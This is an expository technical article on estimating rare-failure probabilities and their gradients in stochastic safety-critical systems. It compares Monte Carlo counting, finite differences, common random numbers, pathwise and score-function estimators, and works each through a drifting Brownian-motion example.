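# Estimating the gradient of a rare failure's probability: why Monte Carlo is noisy and how short, safe samples can replace it

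## What is being estimated: the chance of failure and how it changes

Engineers often build systems that face disturbances nobody can fully predict, such as wind pushing a drone or a pedestrian stepping in front of a self-driving car. No designer can guarantee that such a system will never fail, so engineers estimate how likely it is to fail within a given time. This work draws on probability theory, control engineering and reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns how to act by trial and error.

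To choose an action or adjust an agent, a controller or training algorithm often needs both the chance of failure and its gradient, which is the rate at which that chance changes as another quantity changes. The standard way to estimate the chance of failure is to simulate many runs and count the failures, but this works poorly when failures are rare, and even worse for the gradient. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate both from short runs without failures.

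### The system, the safe set and the risk

Write X for the state of the system, a list of numbers such as positions and speeds. Wang, Chern and Nakahira (2024), in *Generalizable Physics-Informed Learning for Stochastic Safety-Critical Systems*, describe its motion with a stochastic differential equation, which is an equation of motion with a random term:

dX = (f(X) + g(X)U) dt + σ(X) dW

Over a short time dt, the state moves because of its own dynamics, the control action and random noise. The term f(X) dt is the motion the system would have without any control. U is the control action, such as a motor force, and g(X) converts it into motion. W is Brownian motion, the standard model of continuous noise. Over the time dt it changes by a normally distributed random amount with mean zero and variance dt, independent of the past, and σ(X) scales this noise. A policy is a rule that determines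 U from the current state. The state can also include things the controller can't influence, such as a moving obstacle.

The safe set is the collection of states that count as acceptable, and its edge is the failure boundary. The exit time τ is the first moment at which the state leaves the safe set. Fix a policy and a horizon T, the length of time over which failure counts. The risk probability is then

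p(x, T) = P(τ ≤ T, starting from X = x)

and the safety probability is 1 − p. Readers who go to the literature should watch the names here. *A Generalizable Physics-informed Learning Framework for Risk Probability Estimation* (2023) uses "risk probability" for the safety probability itself when the state starts inside the safe set. Little hangs on it, since the gradients of the two are equal in size and opposite in sign.

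Under this definition, one brief exit from the safe set is enough for failure. *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Subramanian and Paternain, 2023) contrasts this with a common alternative, which only limits a cost summed or averaged over the run, such as the share of time spent outside the safe set. A policy that makes exactly one unsafe step in every 1,000-step run is safe 99.9% of the time but fails with probability one. For a car, that one step could be a collision. A limit on the time share can still keep the risk to at most δ if it requires the average safe share over T + 1 steps to be at least 1 − δ/(T + 1). For a 1% risk over 1,000 steps, the policy must be safe 99.999% of the time on average. This also rules out some acceptable policies, such as one that fails in only 0.5% of runs but stays outside the safe set for several steps when it does.

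The Monte Carlo estimate of p is the share of simulated trajectories that fail. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026) describes the naive version for networks whose failures include persistent service degradation. This version runs N independent trajectories for the full horizon and computes the fraction that enter the failure region at least once. Each trajectory yields a single yes or no. The estimate holds for one starting state, one horizon and one policy, so a different starting state needs a new batch of runs.

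### Two gradients, two users

The state gradient is the derivative of p with respect to the starting state x, with the policy held fixed. A controller that must steer away from danger needs this gradient because it gives the direction in which the risk falls fastest. *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificates for Safe Control and Learning* (Wang, Jing and colleagues, 2024) uses it to build a controller. The action affects the long-term safety probability through the product of that probability's state gradient and g(X)U, so the controller can impose a long-term safety condition while checking only the next instant.

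The policy gradient is the derivative of p with respect to the policy's parameters θ, such as the weights of a neural network. A learner that must lower its failure rate needs this gradient. Chen and colleagues consider an agent that maximises its reward plus a weighted safety probability. Gradient ascent on this objective requires the derivatives of both parts. Reinforcement learning has long had a formula for the derivative of the reward part. They suggest that so much earlier work may have settled for cumulative constraints because there was no ready formula for the safety part.

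Shifting the starting state only changes where a trajectory begins, while shifting θ changes the rules of motion at every step. The two derivatives can therefore differ considerably in size, even at the same point, as a simple example shows.

### The running example

Take a state that is a single number, its distance from the failure boundary. It starts at x > 0, drifts away from the boundary at speed λ > 0, and feels unit noise:

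dX = λ dt + dW, with failure when X reaches 0

For example, a drone might be x metres from a wall, with a controller that pushes it away at λ metres per second while gusts shake it. Over time, the drift outweighs the gusts, so failure, if it happens, tends to happen early.

Let p(x) be the chance of ever failing, with no limit on the horizon. To reach 0 from x + y, the state must first lose a distance y and then lose a further x. The drift and the noise are the same everywhere and the noise has no memory, so the two chances multiply:

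p(x + y) = p(x) p(y)

A probability that behaves like this must be an exponential, p(x) = exp(−cx) for some constant c. To find c, look a short time h ahead. The state is then at x + λh + √h·Z, where Z is a standard normal random number. For small enough h the chance of failing within that time is negligible, so the chance of failure now must equal the average of the chances at the places where the state may be next:

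exp(−cx) = exp(−cx) · E[exp(−cλh − c√h·Z)] = exp(−cx) · exp(−cλh + c²h/2)

The second equality uses the standard formula for the average of the exponential of a normal variable. Both sides agree only if c²/2 = cλ, which leaves c = 0 or c = 2λ. The value c = 0 would make failure certain from everywhere, which is impossible for a state that drifts off to infinity. Hence

p(x) = exp(−2λx)

(For a general system, the same balance between now and a moment later becomes the risk equation, a partial differential equation that the risk obeys inside the safe set.)

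This result is classical. MIT's lecture notes *The Reflection Principle. The Distribution of the Maximum. Brownian motion with drift* (2013) state it for unit noise and outline a proof in the same two stages, first the exponential shape and then its rate. In insurance mathematics, where the state is a company's surplus and failure is ruin, *Ruin probability with Parisian delay for a spectrally negative Lévy risk process* (2010) gives the formula for noise of any size σ as exp(−2λx/σ²). Because σ is squared, doubling the noise divides the exponent by four. With λ = 1 and x = 3, raising σ from 1 to 2 increases the chance of failure from 0.0025 to 0.22, a factor of about ninety.

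Differentiating with respect to x gives the state gradient, −2λ exp(−2λx). If the policy's only parameter is the drift speed λ, the policy gradient is −2x exp(−2λx). With λ = 1 and x = 3:

- the risk is exp(−6), about 0.00248
- the state gradient is about −0.00496 per unit of distance
- the policy gradient is about −0.0149 per unit of drift speed.

Real systems have finite horizons, so it is worth checking how much the infinite one distorts. Huang, in *STAT253/317 Lecture 25*, derives the chance that a Brownian motion with drift reaches a given level by a given time. Turned round to fit the present case, with Φ for the standard normal distribution function, the formula is

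p(x, T) = exp(−2λx) · Φ((λT − x)/√T) + Φ(−(λT + x)/√T)

For λ = 1 and x = 3 it gives these values:

| Horizon T | Chance of failing by then |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000088 |
| 3 | 0.00151 |
| 5 | 0.00219 |
| 10 | 0.002465 |
| no limit | 0.002479 |

A horizon of 10 thus leaves out only about half a percent of the risk. The state gradient at T = 10 is −0.00494, within 0.3% of its value for an unlimited horizon. The short formulas are accurate enough for most purposes.

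The reason is the timing of failures. In their paper on physics-informed learning, Wang and colleagues test their method on the same process with the drift pointing towards the boundary, and they give the density of the arrival time. Reversing the sign of λ in their formula multiplies that density by exp(−2λx) without changing its shape. The few trajectories that do fail therefore have the same distribution of arrival times as if the drift pointed towards the boundary, with a mean of x/λ = 3 units of time and a standard deviation of about 1.7. Almost all of them have arrived by time 10. At horizon 1, most have yet to arrive, and the risk is 28 times smaller than the long-run figure.

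### A simulated path can miss its own failure

Checking a simulator against the closed form also reveals a bias separate from random sampling error. The simulator moves the state in steps of length h and checks the boundary only at the end of each step, so it counts a path that crosses and returns between checks as safe. *The joint exit time and exit location law* (2026) puts this error at order √h, because over a short step the noise moves the state by about √h, far more than the drift does. Cutting the step length by a factor of four therefore only halves the error.

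Without correction, the simulation behaves roughly as if the boundary were 0.5826·σ·√h further away. At h = 0.01 the extra distance is 0.058, and the running example's estimated risk is about 0.00221, roughly 11% too low. The gradient shrinks by the same 11%. One known remedy is to move the simulated boundary inwards by the same distance, a rule that *Numerical Computation for Backward Doubly SDEs with random terminal time* (2014) takes from Gobet and Menozzi. Reducing the bias to 1% only by shrinking the step would take a step of about 0.00007, or more than 130,000 steps for each trajectory of length 10.

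A correction that takes less computation is to calculate, for each step, the chance that the path touched the boundary between the step's start and end. Huang's notes give the formula. If a step of length h starts at distance a from the boundary and ends at distance b, both on the safe side, then with unit noise the chance of a hidden crossing is exp(−2ab/h), whatever the drift. For a = b = 0.1 and h = 0.01, that is 13.5%. The correction removes the bias entirely in the running example, because the boundary is a single point and the drift is constant. For curved boundaries and varying drift it is only approximate, but *The joint exit time and exit location law* reports that it still reduces the error from order √h to order h.

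### Relative error

The relative error of an estimate is its error divided by the true value, and for rare failures it is usually the measure that matters. Suppose a method estimates the risk to within 0.001. In the running example with λ = 1, the risk is 0.4 at a distance of 0.46 from the boundary, so an error of 0.001 is 0.25% of the true value, too small to affect any decision. At a distance of 4.6, the risk is 0.0001, and the same error is ten times the true value. The estimate could be 0.0011, which is the true risk at a distance of 3.4, or zero.

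Such an estimate still shows that the risk is below 1%, which may be enough for someone who only needs to meet that threshold. But it cannot distinguish a risk of one in ten thousand from one in a thousand, or rank two policies whose risks both lie in that range.

A hundred simulated runs from x = 3 contain no failure about 78% of the time, and the estimate is then exactly 0. Its absolute error is only 0.0025, which looks harmless, but its relative error is 100%. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) treats such a zero as a substantial error for this reason.

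The rare-event literature also uses "relative error" more narrowly, to mean the spread of a single simulation run relative to the mean. Lam and Meesena (2026), in *Safe Start*, define it as the standard deviation per run divided by p, which for plain counting is √((1 − p)/p). That is 1.2 for a risk of 0.4, about 20 for the running example, and about 100 for a risk of 0.0001. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020), on testing safety-critical systems, uses the same name for the square of this quantity, so figures from different papers may not be directly comparable.

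Lam and Meesena's setting also gives a reason beyond convention to care about relative error. Their decision-maker minimises an ordinary cost plus γ times the probability p of catastrophe. For the second term to matter, γ must be of the order of 1/p at the best decision. If p is 0.0001, γ is about 10,000, so an absolute error of 0.001 in the probability becomes an error of 10 in a term that should be about 1.

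The gradient needs the same care because its size varies as much as the risk does. Lam and Meesena point out that risky decisions can have exponentially larger gradients than safe ones. In the running example at x = 3, the policy gradient is about −3.3 when the drift speed is 0.1 and −0.0149 when it is 1. The ratio is more than 200, so no single absolute tolerance suits both. The changes in risk that a gradient measures are even smaller than the risk itself. Moving the start from 3 to 3.1 lowers the chance of failure from 0.00248 to 0.00203, and this difference of 0.00045 is less than half of the error that was harmless at 0.4.

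## Why counting rare failures is noisy and dividing by a small step makes it worse

A simulated run contributes 1 to a Monte Carlo count if the trajectory fails and 0 if it does not. Call this outcome I. Its mean is p, the risk. Since 0² = 0 and 1² = 1, the mean of I² is also p, so the variance of a single run is p − p² = p(1 − p). Averaging N independent runs divides the variance by N. With p̂ for the estimate,

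Var(p̂) = p(1 − p)/N

The typical error is the square root of this. Dividing it by p gives the relative error:

√((1 − p)/(pN)) ≈ 1/√(pN)

The product pN is the expected number of failures in N runs, so the accuracy depends on how many failures the simulation produces, regardless of the number of safe runs. Reaching a relative error of 10% takes about 100 failures, and reaching 1% takes about 10,000.

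In the running example with λ = 1 and x = 3, one trajectory in 403 fails, so estimating the failure probability with a 10% error takes about 40,000 trajectories. Each extra unit of distance from the boundary multiplies that number by e², about 7.4, so it reaches 16 million at x = 6.

These figures are for the typical error, and about a third of estimates will miss by more. Being 95% sure of landing within 10% of the true risk takes about 155,000 trajectories if the estimate is roughly normally distributed. Lam and Meesena instead use Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution, and their formula gives about 800,000. Either way, the number grows in proportion to 1/p.

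For real systems it can become very large. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* puts the accident rate of human drivers at around 1.5 per 100 million miles. Observing 100 accidents at that rate would take almost 7 billion miles of driving. Simulation makes the miles cheaper, but it doesn't change how many of them the count needs. (Importance sampling does, by making failures more common in the simulation and correcting for it afterwards.)

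### When no run fails

In the running example, a batch of up to 279 runs is more likely than not to contain no failures. When that happens, the estimated probability is zero and so is its estimated error, because people usually substitute p̂ for the unknown p in the variance formula. A reader who saw only these two numbers would conclude that the system never fails and that the estimate is exact.

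A batch without failures does still put a limit on the risk. If the risk is p, the chance that N independent runs all stay safe is (1 − p)^N. Values of p for which this chance is below 5% are hard to reconcile with the result, so keep only those with

(1 − p)^N ≥ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives N·ln(1 − p) ≥ ln 0.05, which is about −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and therefore

p ≤ 3/N

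Statisticians call this the rule of three. If a hundred runs all stay safe, we can be 95% confident that the risk is at most 3%. The true risk from x = 3 is one-twelfth of that bound.

It takes 30,000 runs without a failure to show that a risk is at most one in ten thousand. At the human accident rate above, it takes 200 million miles without an accident to show that a self-driving car has no more accidents than human drivers. If a system's true risk equals the limit, 3/N, a batch of N runs has only a 5% chance of having no failures, so the test is practical only for systems that are a good deal safer than the limit.

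### One state at a time, over the whole horizon

The 40,000 trajectories give the risk at a single starting state. With a horizon of 10 and a simulation step of 0.01, each trajectory has 1,000 steps, for a total of 40 million. A run can stop as soon as it fails, but 99.75% of the runs don't fail and have to continue to the end.

A drone's state might have six coordinates, three for position and three for velocity. A grid with 20 values for each has 64 million points, and each point needs its own batch. *A Generalizable Physics-informed Learning Framework for Risk Probability Estimation* points out that most methods have to repeat all of this when a parameter of the system changes. If the simulator records when each failure happens, though, one batch gives the risk for every horizon up to the longest.

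The Monte Carlo error depends only on p and N, and a longer horizon just makes each run proportionally longer. The same paper also attributes the amount of computation needed to long horizons, on the grounds that the number of possible trajectories grows exponentially with the horizon, but that number does not affect the error.

Shortening the horizon increases the work in the running example. At a horizon of 1, each run takes a tenth of the steps, but the risk is 28 times smaller, so a 10% error needs 28 times as many runs. Together these runs take nearly three times as many steps as before, and they estimate the risk over the wrong horizon. A method that uses short runs therefore has to measure something other than failures.

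### The noise of a finite difference

The obvious way to estimate the gradient is to estimate the risk at two nearby points and divide the difference by the distance between them. This is a finite difference. The central version puts the two points at equal distances h on either side of x:

D = (p̂(x + h) − p̂(x − h)) / 2h

Suppose that each estimate uses its own N independent runs. The variances of the two estimates add up, and for small h and small p each is close to p/N. Dividing by 2h divides the variance by 4h², so

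Var(D) ≈ p/(2Nh²)

The true gradient in the running example is −2λp. Relative to its size, the noise in D is

1/(2√2·λh·√(pN))

which is the relative error of the probability divided by 2√2·λh, or by 2.8h when λ = 1.

With 10,000 trajectories at each point, the relative error of the probability is 20%. The noise in the gradient estimate is about 71% of the gradient when h = 0.1 and about seven times the gradient when h = 0.01.

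A smaller step h makes the gradient estimate noisier relative to its size because the two risks get closer together while the noise in each risk estimate stays the same. Between x = 2.9 and x = 3.1, the risk falls by 0.0010, and the noise in the difference is 0.0007. Between 2.99 and 3.01, the risk falls by only 0.0001, or about one failure in 10,000 runs, and the noise is still 0.0007. *A Generalizable Physics-informed Learning Framework* attributes the problem to a tiny divisor that amplifies the sampling noise. That is a fair summary, although dividing by 2h enlarges the difference and its noise equally, so the division itself doesn't change their ratio.

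A controller that uses such an estimate to steer will sometimes go the wrong way. The estimated gradient has the wrong sign in about 7% of cases with h = 0.1 and in 42% with h = 0.01, which is little better than guessing.

With small batches of 100 runs at each of 2.9 and 3.1, there is a 60% chance that neither batch contains a failure, which makes the estimated gradient exactly zero. If the batches differ by a single failure, the estimate is 0.05 in size, ten times the true value, and no estimate between these two is possible. The rule of three doesn't help much. When neither batch contains a failure, it puts each risk between 0 and 0.03, so the difference could be as large as 0.03 in either direction and the gradient as large as 0.15, thirty times the true size.

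### Bias and the best step

A larger step reduces the noise, but the finite difference then measures the average slope over a wider interval and not the slope at x. Expand the two risks around x:

p(x ± h) = p(x) ± h·p′(x) + (h²/2)·p″(x) ± (h³/6)·p‴(x) + …

In the central difference the terms with p and p″ cancel, leaving

(p(x + h) − p(x − h)) / 2h = p′(x) + (h²/6)·p‴(x) + …

The last term is the bias. For p = exp(−2λx), the third derivative is 4λ² times the first, so the bias is 2λ²h²/3 times the gradient. At h = 0.1 and λ = 1, this is 0.7% of the gradient, far below the noise.

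A one-sided difference, which uses x and x + h, saves a batch of runs when the risk at x is needed anyway. But its p″ term doesn't cancel, and at h = 0.1 the estimate is about 9% too small. For the same h, its noise is also twice that of a central difference, because its two points are h apart instead of 2h.

The mean square error is the square of the bias plus the variance. With λ = 1 and everything relative to the true gradient, it is

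(2h²/3)² + 1/(8h²pN)

The derivative of this with respect to h is zero when

h⁶ = 9/(64pN)

With N = 10,000, the best step is 0.42, where a bias of 12% and noise of 17% combine to a total error of about 21%. These formulas keep only the leading terms. Using the exact risks at the two points gives almost the same best step, but a total error of 23%.

So 20,000 trajectories give the gradient about as accurately as 10,000 give the risk, but the step is no longer small. It puts the two starting points at 2.58 and 3.42, where the risks differ by a factor of more than five. Haugh (2017) remarks in *Estimating the Greeks* that the best step is often surprisingly large. He cites an example from finance in which a contract pays out only if a share price ends above a set level. The price starts at 100, and the best step for estimating the effect of that starting price is about 4.

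The policy gradient behaves the same way here, because the risk depends on λ and x only through their product. At x = 3, the best step in the drift speed is a third of 0.42, or 0.14, and the total error is the same. But a real policy has many more parameters, and a central difference for each of 10,000 network weights takes 20,000 batches of runs. One way to avoid this is simultaneous perturbation, which shifts all the parameters at once in a random direction.

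A more serious problem is that the error falls slowly as N grows. Since the best h shrinks as N^(−1/6) and the bias is proportional to h², the total error shrinks as N^(−1/3). Making it ten times smaller takes a thousand times as many runs, compared with a hundred times as many for the risk itself. In the running example, reducing the error to 1% takes about 4 million trajectories for the risk and about 87 million at each of the two points for the gradient.

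Lam, Zhang and Zhang (2019), in *Enhanced Balancing of Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Stochastic Estimation*, give the general formulas, which also yield the step of 0.42. For one-sided differences the rate is only N^(−1/4). Glynn (1989), in *Optimization of Stochastic Systems via Simulation*, proved limit theorems for finite-difference estimators, and Zazanis and Suri (1993), in *Convergence Rates of Finite-Difference Sensitivity Estimates for Stochastic Systems*, derived an expression for the best step. Glynn also showed that the rate can come arbitrarily close to N^(−1/2) if the function is smooth enough. The paper with this result also proposed approximating the function over its whole range, which for the risk would mean using runs from many starting states together.

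### Choosing the step without knowing the answer

The best step depends on p and its third derivative, which are unknown when the gradient has to be estimated. In practice, people often try several steps and pick one that looks right. In the running example, halving the best step raises the total error from 23% to 35%, and doubling it raises the error to 57%.

*Geometry, Energy and Sensitivity in Stochastic Proton Dynamics* (2025) shows both kinds of mistake in a physical model. It estimates the effect of a model parameter using three step sizes and compares the results with those of a more accurate method. A step of 10% of the parameter's value gives a smooth curve that is clearly too small in magnitude, while a step of 0.01% gives a result swamped by noise. Only the 0.55% step gives a usable result, close to that of the more accurate method.

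In power-grid planning, engineers estimate how a small change in a plant's capacity affects the reliability of supply. According to *A Gradient-Based Capacity Accreditation Framework in Resource Adequacy* (2026), they typically choose the smallest change whose effect exceeds a set noise threshold. *Adaptive Finite-Difference Interval Estimation for Noisy Derivative-Free Optimization* (2021) automates a similar choice with an algorithm that takes the noise level as known and adjusts a trial step until a test ratio falls between two bounds.

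Lam, Zhang and Zhang instead spread the runs over a sequence of step sizes, with carefully chosen weights. For central differences with large N, this reduces the mean square error to at most 67% of what a single step size would give, whatever the unknown constants are. The typical error falls by about 18%, but it still shrinks at the rate N^(−1/3).

In *Near-Oracle Robustification of Finite-Difference Stochastic Gradient Estimators via Cheap Pilot Calibration*, Li, Lam and Peng (2026) use a small share of the simulation runs to roughly estimate the noise and the third derivative. They calculate the best step from these estimates and use the remaining runs for an ordinary finite difference. As the total number of runs grows, the error approaches what it would be if the best step were known from the start. They tested the method on a queue, estimating how the total time that the first ten customers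 spend in the system depends on the arrival rate. None of the three fixed steps they tried did well at every arrival rate, and the pilot method did better than all three at every rate with the same number of runs.

Rough estimates are good enough because the best step varies with only the sixth root of the noise variance and the cube root of the third derivative. If the pilot estimate of the third derivative is off by a factor of two, the step is off by only 26% and the total error rises by about a tenth.

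This is harder for rare failures than for a queue, because the pilot has to contain some failures. In the running example, a pilot that takes 5% of the 20,000 runs will contain two or three, too few to estimate a third derivative even roughly. The guarantee holds for large budgets, and for a rare event the budget must be large enough that the pilot alone contains many failures.

### Sharing the random numbers

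So far the two batches have been independent, so their errors have added up. A simulator can reduce the combined error by using the same random numbers for both points, a technique known as common random numbers. In the drone example, both simulated flights then meet the same gusts, and subtracting one result from the other cancels much of the random error.

In the running example, two trajectories that start at x − h and x + h and are driven by the same noise stay exactly 2h apart, so the one that starts further from failure can fail only if the nearer one does too. With h = 0.1 and 10,000 pairs, the nearer start produces about 30 failures and the further one about 20. The outcomes therefore differ in about 10 pairs, and the gradient estimate depends only on the number of such pairs. A count with a mean of 10 typically varies by √10, or about 3.2, so the noise is 32%, down from 71% with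 independent runs. The estimate can be zero, but it never has the wrong sign.

With h = 0.01, only about one pair in 10,000 differs. The noise is then 100%, which is a great improvement on 700% but still useless, and in 37% of cases no pair differs at all. In general the expected number of differing pairs is about 4λhpN, so the relative noise is

1/√(4λhpN)

It still grows as h shrinks, though with 1/√h where it grew with 1/h before.

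The table compares the two approaches, with 10,000 trajectories at each point. It uses the exact risks, so the figure for independent runs at h = 0.1 is 72% rather than the 71% given by the approximate formula.

| Step h | Bias | Total error, independent runs | Total error, shared random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.007% | 709% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 72% | 32% |
| 0.2 | 2.7% | 37% | 23% |
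| 0.42 | 12% | 23% | 20% |
| 1 | 81% | 82% | 82% |

Sharing helps most when the step is too small. If each approach uses its own best step, the advantage at this budget is modest, with a total error of just under 20% with sharing (at h = 0.35) and 23% without. The advantage grows with the budget, because with sharing the best step shrinks as N^(−1/5) and the error as N^(−2/5). Reaching an error of 1% takes about 15 million pairs with sharing, compared with 87 million independent runs at each point.

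The divisor doesn't disappear altogether because the outcome is a yes or a no. Giles explains this in *Stochastic Simulation* for any outcome with a jump. When the step h is small, the two trajectories of a pair almost always end on the same side of the jump. Only a fraction of pairs proportional to h end on opposite sides, but their outcomes differ by a full unit however small h is, so the variance of the difference is proportional to h. Dividing that variance by 4h² leaves a variance proportional to 1/h.

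Shared noise helps much more when the outcome changes smoothly. Suppose we want to estimate how the starting distance affects the lowest point the state reaches, letting trajectories continue past the boundary. With shared noise, the lowest points of the two trajectories differ by exactly 2h in every pair, so the finite difference is always exactly 1. Recording only whether the lowest point is below zero throws that information away. Giles gives a less extreme example from finance, a contract whose payoff rises continuously with the average price of five assets. With independent random numbers and small steps, the standard deviation of the estimated derivative reaches a few hundredths. With shared random numbers, it stays below 0.0005 even for very small steps.

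*On the Convergence Rates of IPA and FDC Derivative Estimators* (L'Ecuyer and Perron, 1994) compares finite differences that share random numbers with infinitesimal perturbation analysis, which differentiates each simulated trajectory directly. Under the conditions usually required for infinitesimal perturbation analysis, the finite difference also reaches the rate N^(−1/2) if the step shrinks fast enough, and the two methods are typically almost equally accurate. Those conditions require continuity and smoothness, which a count of failures lacks because an arbitrarily small shift can turn a safe trajectory into a failed one.

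In *Reliability Sensitivity with Response Gradient*, Au and Cao (2025) find the same 1/h growth for failure probabilities in structural engineering. They blame it for many spurious results by people who were unaware of it, and propose an estimator that avoids the finite difference.

Common random numbers also require a simulator that can replay its noise. Nobody can fly a real drone through the same gusts twice, so physical tests give only independent runs. Haugh cautions that even in simulation the gain isn't guaranteed, and that the two runs must be carefully synchronised so that each random number is used for the same purpose in both. If the system magnifies small differences, the two trajectories may drift so far apart before any failure that their outcomes are almost unrelated. The estimate is then about as noisy as with independent runs.

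## Gradient formulas without a small step, and why they still depend on failures

Two classical methods estimate the gradient from runs at a single parameter value, so they do not need a finite-difference step. Pathwise differentiation calculates how each simulated path would change with the parameter, and the score-function method calculates how the probability of each path would change.

### Differentiating each path

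Pathwise differentiation, also called infinitesimal perturbation analysis, keeps the random numbers fixed. With fixed gusts, the drone's distance from the wall at time t is

X(t) = x + λt + W(t)

and raising the drift speed λ by a small ε moves the drone εt further away. To find the derivative of an average outcome, we differentiate the outcome of each run and average the results. Take the lowest point of a path, which the path reaches at some time t\*. Raising λ by ε lifts that point by εt\*, so the average of t\* over many runs is the derivative of the average lowest point.

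This doesn't work for failure, because the outcome is only a yes or a no. After a tiny change in λ, a path whose lowest point is 0.3 above the boundary is still safe, and one that goes 0.3 past it still fails. The outcome therefore has a derivative of zero for every path except those whose lowest point is exactly zero, and those have probability zero. The average is zero however many runs we simulate, but the true derivative is −0.0149, all of which comes from paths that only just touch the boundary.

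Au and Cao found a way to bring those paths back into the average. They describe each run by a single number Y and count it as a failure if Y is at or above a threshold y. Let G be the pathwise derivative of Y with respect to the parameter α. If α rises by a small Δ, Y becomes roughly Y + GΔ, so the run now fails if Y ≥ y − GΔ. Among runs with the same G, the share that fails grows by GΔ times the density of Y at the threshold. Averaging over G and dividing by Δ gives

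∂P(Y ≥ y)/∂α = f(y) · E[G | Y = y]

where f is the density of Y. The density measures how many paths only just touch the threshold, and the second factor is how fast the parameter moves them.

In the running example, let Y be the lowest point with its sign reversed, so that failure means Y ≥ 0 and G is −t\*. The chance that the lowest point is at or below a level m is exp(−2λ(x − m)), so the density of Y at zero is 2λ·exp(−2λx), or 0.00496. A path that just touches zero does so after 3 units of time on average, so the average of G for such paths is −3. Multiplying this by the density gives the correct gradient, −0.0149.

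No simulated path has a lowest point of exactly zero, so Au and Cao use kernel smoothing, which averages over the paths near the threshold and gives the nearest ones the most weight:

(1/N) · Σ G·K((Y − y)/w)/w

Here the kernel K is a bell curve of width w. A narrow kernel makes the estimate noisy because it uses few paths, while a wide one makes it biased. The width plays the same role as the step in a finite difference with shared random numbers. The best width shrinks as N^(−1/5) and the error as N^(−2/5), the same rates as for that method.

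In the running example, with 10,000 runs, the best smoothing width is about 0.25 and the total error is about 20%. The finite difference needs 10,000 pairs of runs to reach the same accuracy, so smoothing halves the number of runs. Only about 26 of the 10,000 paths have their lowest point within 0.25 of the boundary: 16 near misses and 10 failures. Near misses carry information, but they are no more common than failures overall. The simulation also has to continue past the boundary to measure how far each failed path goes, but a real drone can't continue after hitting a wall.

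For rare failures, Au and Cao combine the formula with Subset Simulation, a method that works towards extreme outcomes in stages. They used 1,000 samples at each of three levels, enough to reach probabilities of about one in a thousand. In one test, a structure is shaken randomly for 20 seconds and fails if its displacement exceeds a limit. They compared the results with central differences that used 10 million samples at each point. The estimates agreed well for the structure's damping, but for its natural frequency the spread over 1,000 repetitions was about ten times as wide. Au and Cao write that they don't yet understand why.

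Another test concerns the buckling of a five-storey building. The stiffness of the second storey matters only when that storey is the weakest, which happens in one run out of five. The other 80% of runs contribute zero to the estimate, which makes it noisier in much the same way as rare failures do.

### Differentiating the probability of each path

The score-function method leaves the outcome of each path alone and differentiates its probability. Statisticians also call it the likelihood-ratio method, and its best-known form in reinforcement learning is an algorithm named REINFORCE. The risk is the sum of the outcome I (1 for a failed path, 0 for a safe one) times the probability of the path, over all possible paths (or an integral, if they form a continuum). Only the probability depends on the parameter, and the derivative of any positive function P equals P times the derivative of log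 P. Hence

∇p = E[I·S], with S = ∇ log P(path)

S is the score. The formula never differentiates I, so the jump from safe to failed does no harm.

In the running example, each simulation step of length h changes the position by a normally distributed amount ΔX with mean λh and variance h. Apart from a constant, the log of its density is −(ΔX − λh)²/(2h). The derivative of this with respect to λ is ΔX − λh, which is the noise in that step. The densities of the steps multiply, so their logs add, and the score of a path is the total noise along it.

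Noise after a failure can't change the outcome and averages to zero, so the sum can stop at the time of failure τ. At that moment, x + λτ plus the total noise is zero, so the score is −(x + λτ). A drone that starts 3 metres from the wall and hits it after 3 seconds has a score of −6, because the gusts have cancelled both the starting distance and the 3 metres the controller added. The average score of the failed paths is also −6. Multiplying it by the risk, 0.00248, gives a gradient of −0.0149.

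Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues (2019), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence*, state this relation for any event:

∇p/p = E[S | failure]

The relative change in the risk is the average score of the runs that fail.

To find out how many runs this takes, note that the scores of the failed paths have a mean of −6 and a variance of 3, so their mean square is 39. Safe paths contribute zero. The variance of a single run's contribution is therefore 39p − (6p)², or 0.0965, and a 10% error takes

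0.0965/0.00149² ≈ 44,000 runs.

Estimating the risk to the same accuracy takes 40,000 runs. The gradient estimate needs about 108 failures and the risk estimate needs 100. The gradient estimate has no bias from a step or a kernel, so its error shrinks as N^(−1/2). Reaching an error of 1% takes 4.4 million runs, compared with 15 million pairs of runs for a finite difference with shared random numbers. The same runs also give the derivative for every parameter of the policy, so a network with 10,000 weights needs no extra batches.

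The state gradient is harder to get this way. Moving the starting point changes only the probability of the first step, so the score is the noise in that step divided by h, which has variance 1/h. With h = 0.01, reducing the error to 10% takes about a million runs.

### Safe runs give the same gradient, with more noise

The probabilities of all paths add up to 1 whatever the parameter is, so the derivative of their sum is zero. That derivative is the average score, and hence E[S] = 0. Splitting the average into failed and safe paths gives

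∇p = E[I·S] = −E[(1 − I)·S]

The last expression contains no failed paths, so someone who kept only the safe runs and knew the total number of runs could still compute the gradient of the risk.

The reason is that the paths with the worst gusts have failed and dropped out, which leaves slightly favourable gusts on average among the rest. In the running example with a horizon of 10, the total noise in a safe run averages about +0.0149. But a safe run lasts for the whole horizon, so its total noise has a variance of about 10 and a typical size of 3.2. Finding an average of 0.0149 to within 10% among numbers that scatter by 3.2 takes

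(3.16/0.00149)² ≈ 4.5 million runs,

about a hundred times as many as with the failed paths. (These figures use the short formulas for an unlimited horizon. The exact ones for a horizon of 10 differ by less than 3%.)

The gap widens as failures become rarer. The number of runs needed grows as 1/p when the estimate uses failed paths and as 1/p² when it uses safe paths. For a start at x = 6 and a horizon of 20, the estimate needs 17 million runs with failed paths and 370 billion with safe ones.

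Discarding the failures doesn't reduce the noise, because it removes the runs in which the parameter has a large effect and keeps those in which the effect is barely detectable. It is generally better to use the rarer outcome. If an untrained policy fails in 95% of its runs, for example, the safe runs are more informative.

The variance of the score also grows in proportion to the horizon. The score is a sum over time steps, and each step's contribution has mean zero given everything that happened before, so the variances add. The table gives the number of runs needed for a 10% error in the running example, where extending the horizon beyond 10 hardly changes the risk.

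| Horizon | Failed runs, score stopped at failure | Failed runs, score over the whole horizon | Safe runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 44,000 | 51,000 | 4.5 million |
| 100 | 44,000 | 150,000 | 45 million |
| 1,000 | 44,000 | 1.2 million | 450 million |

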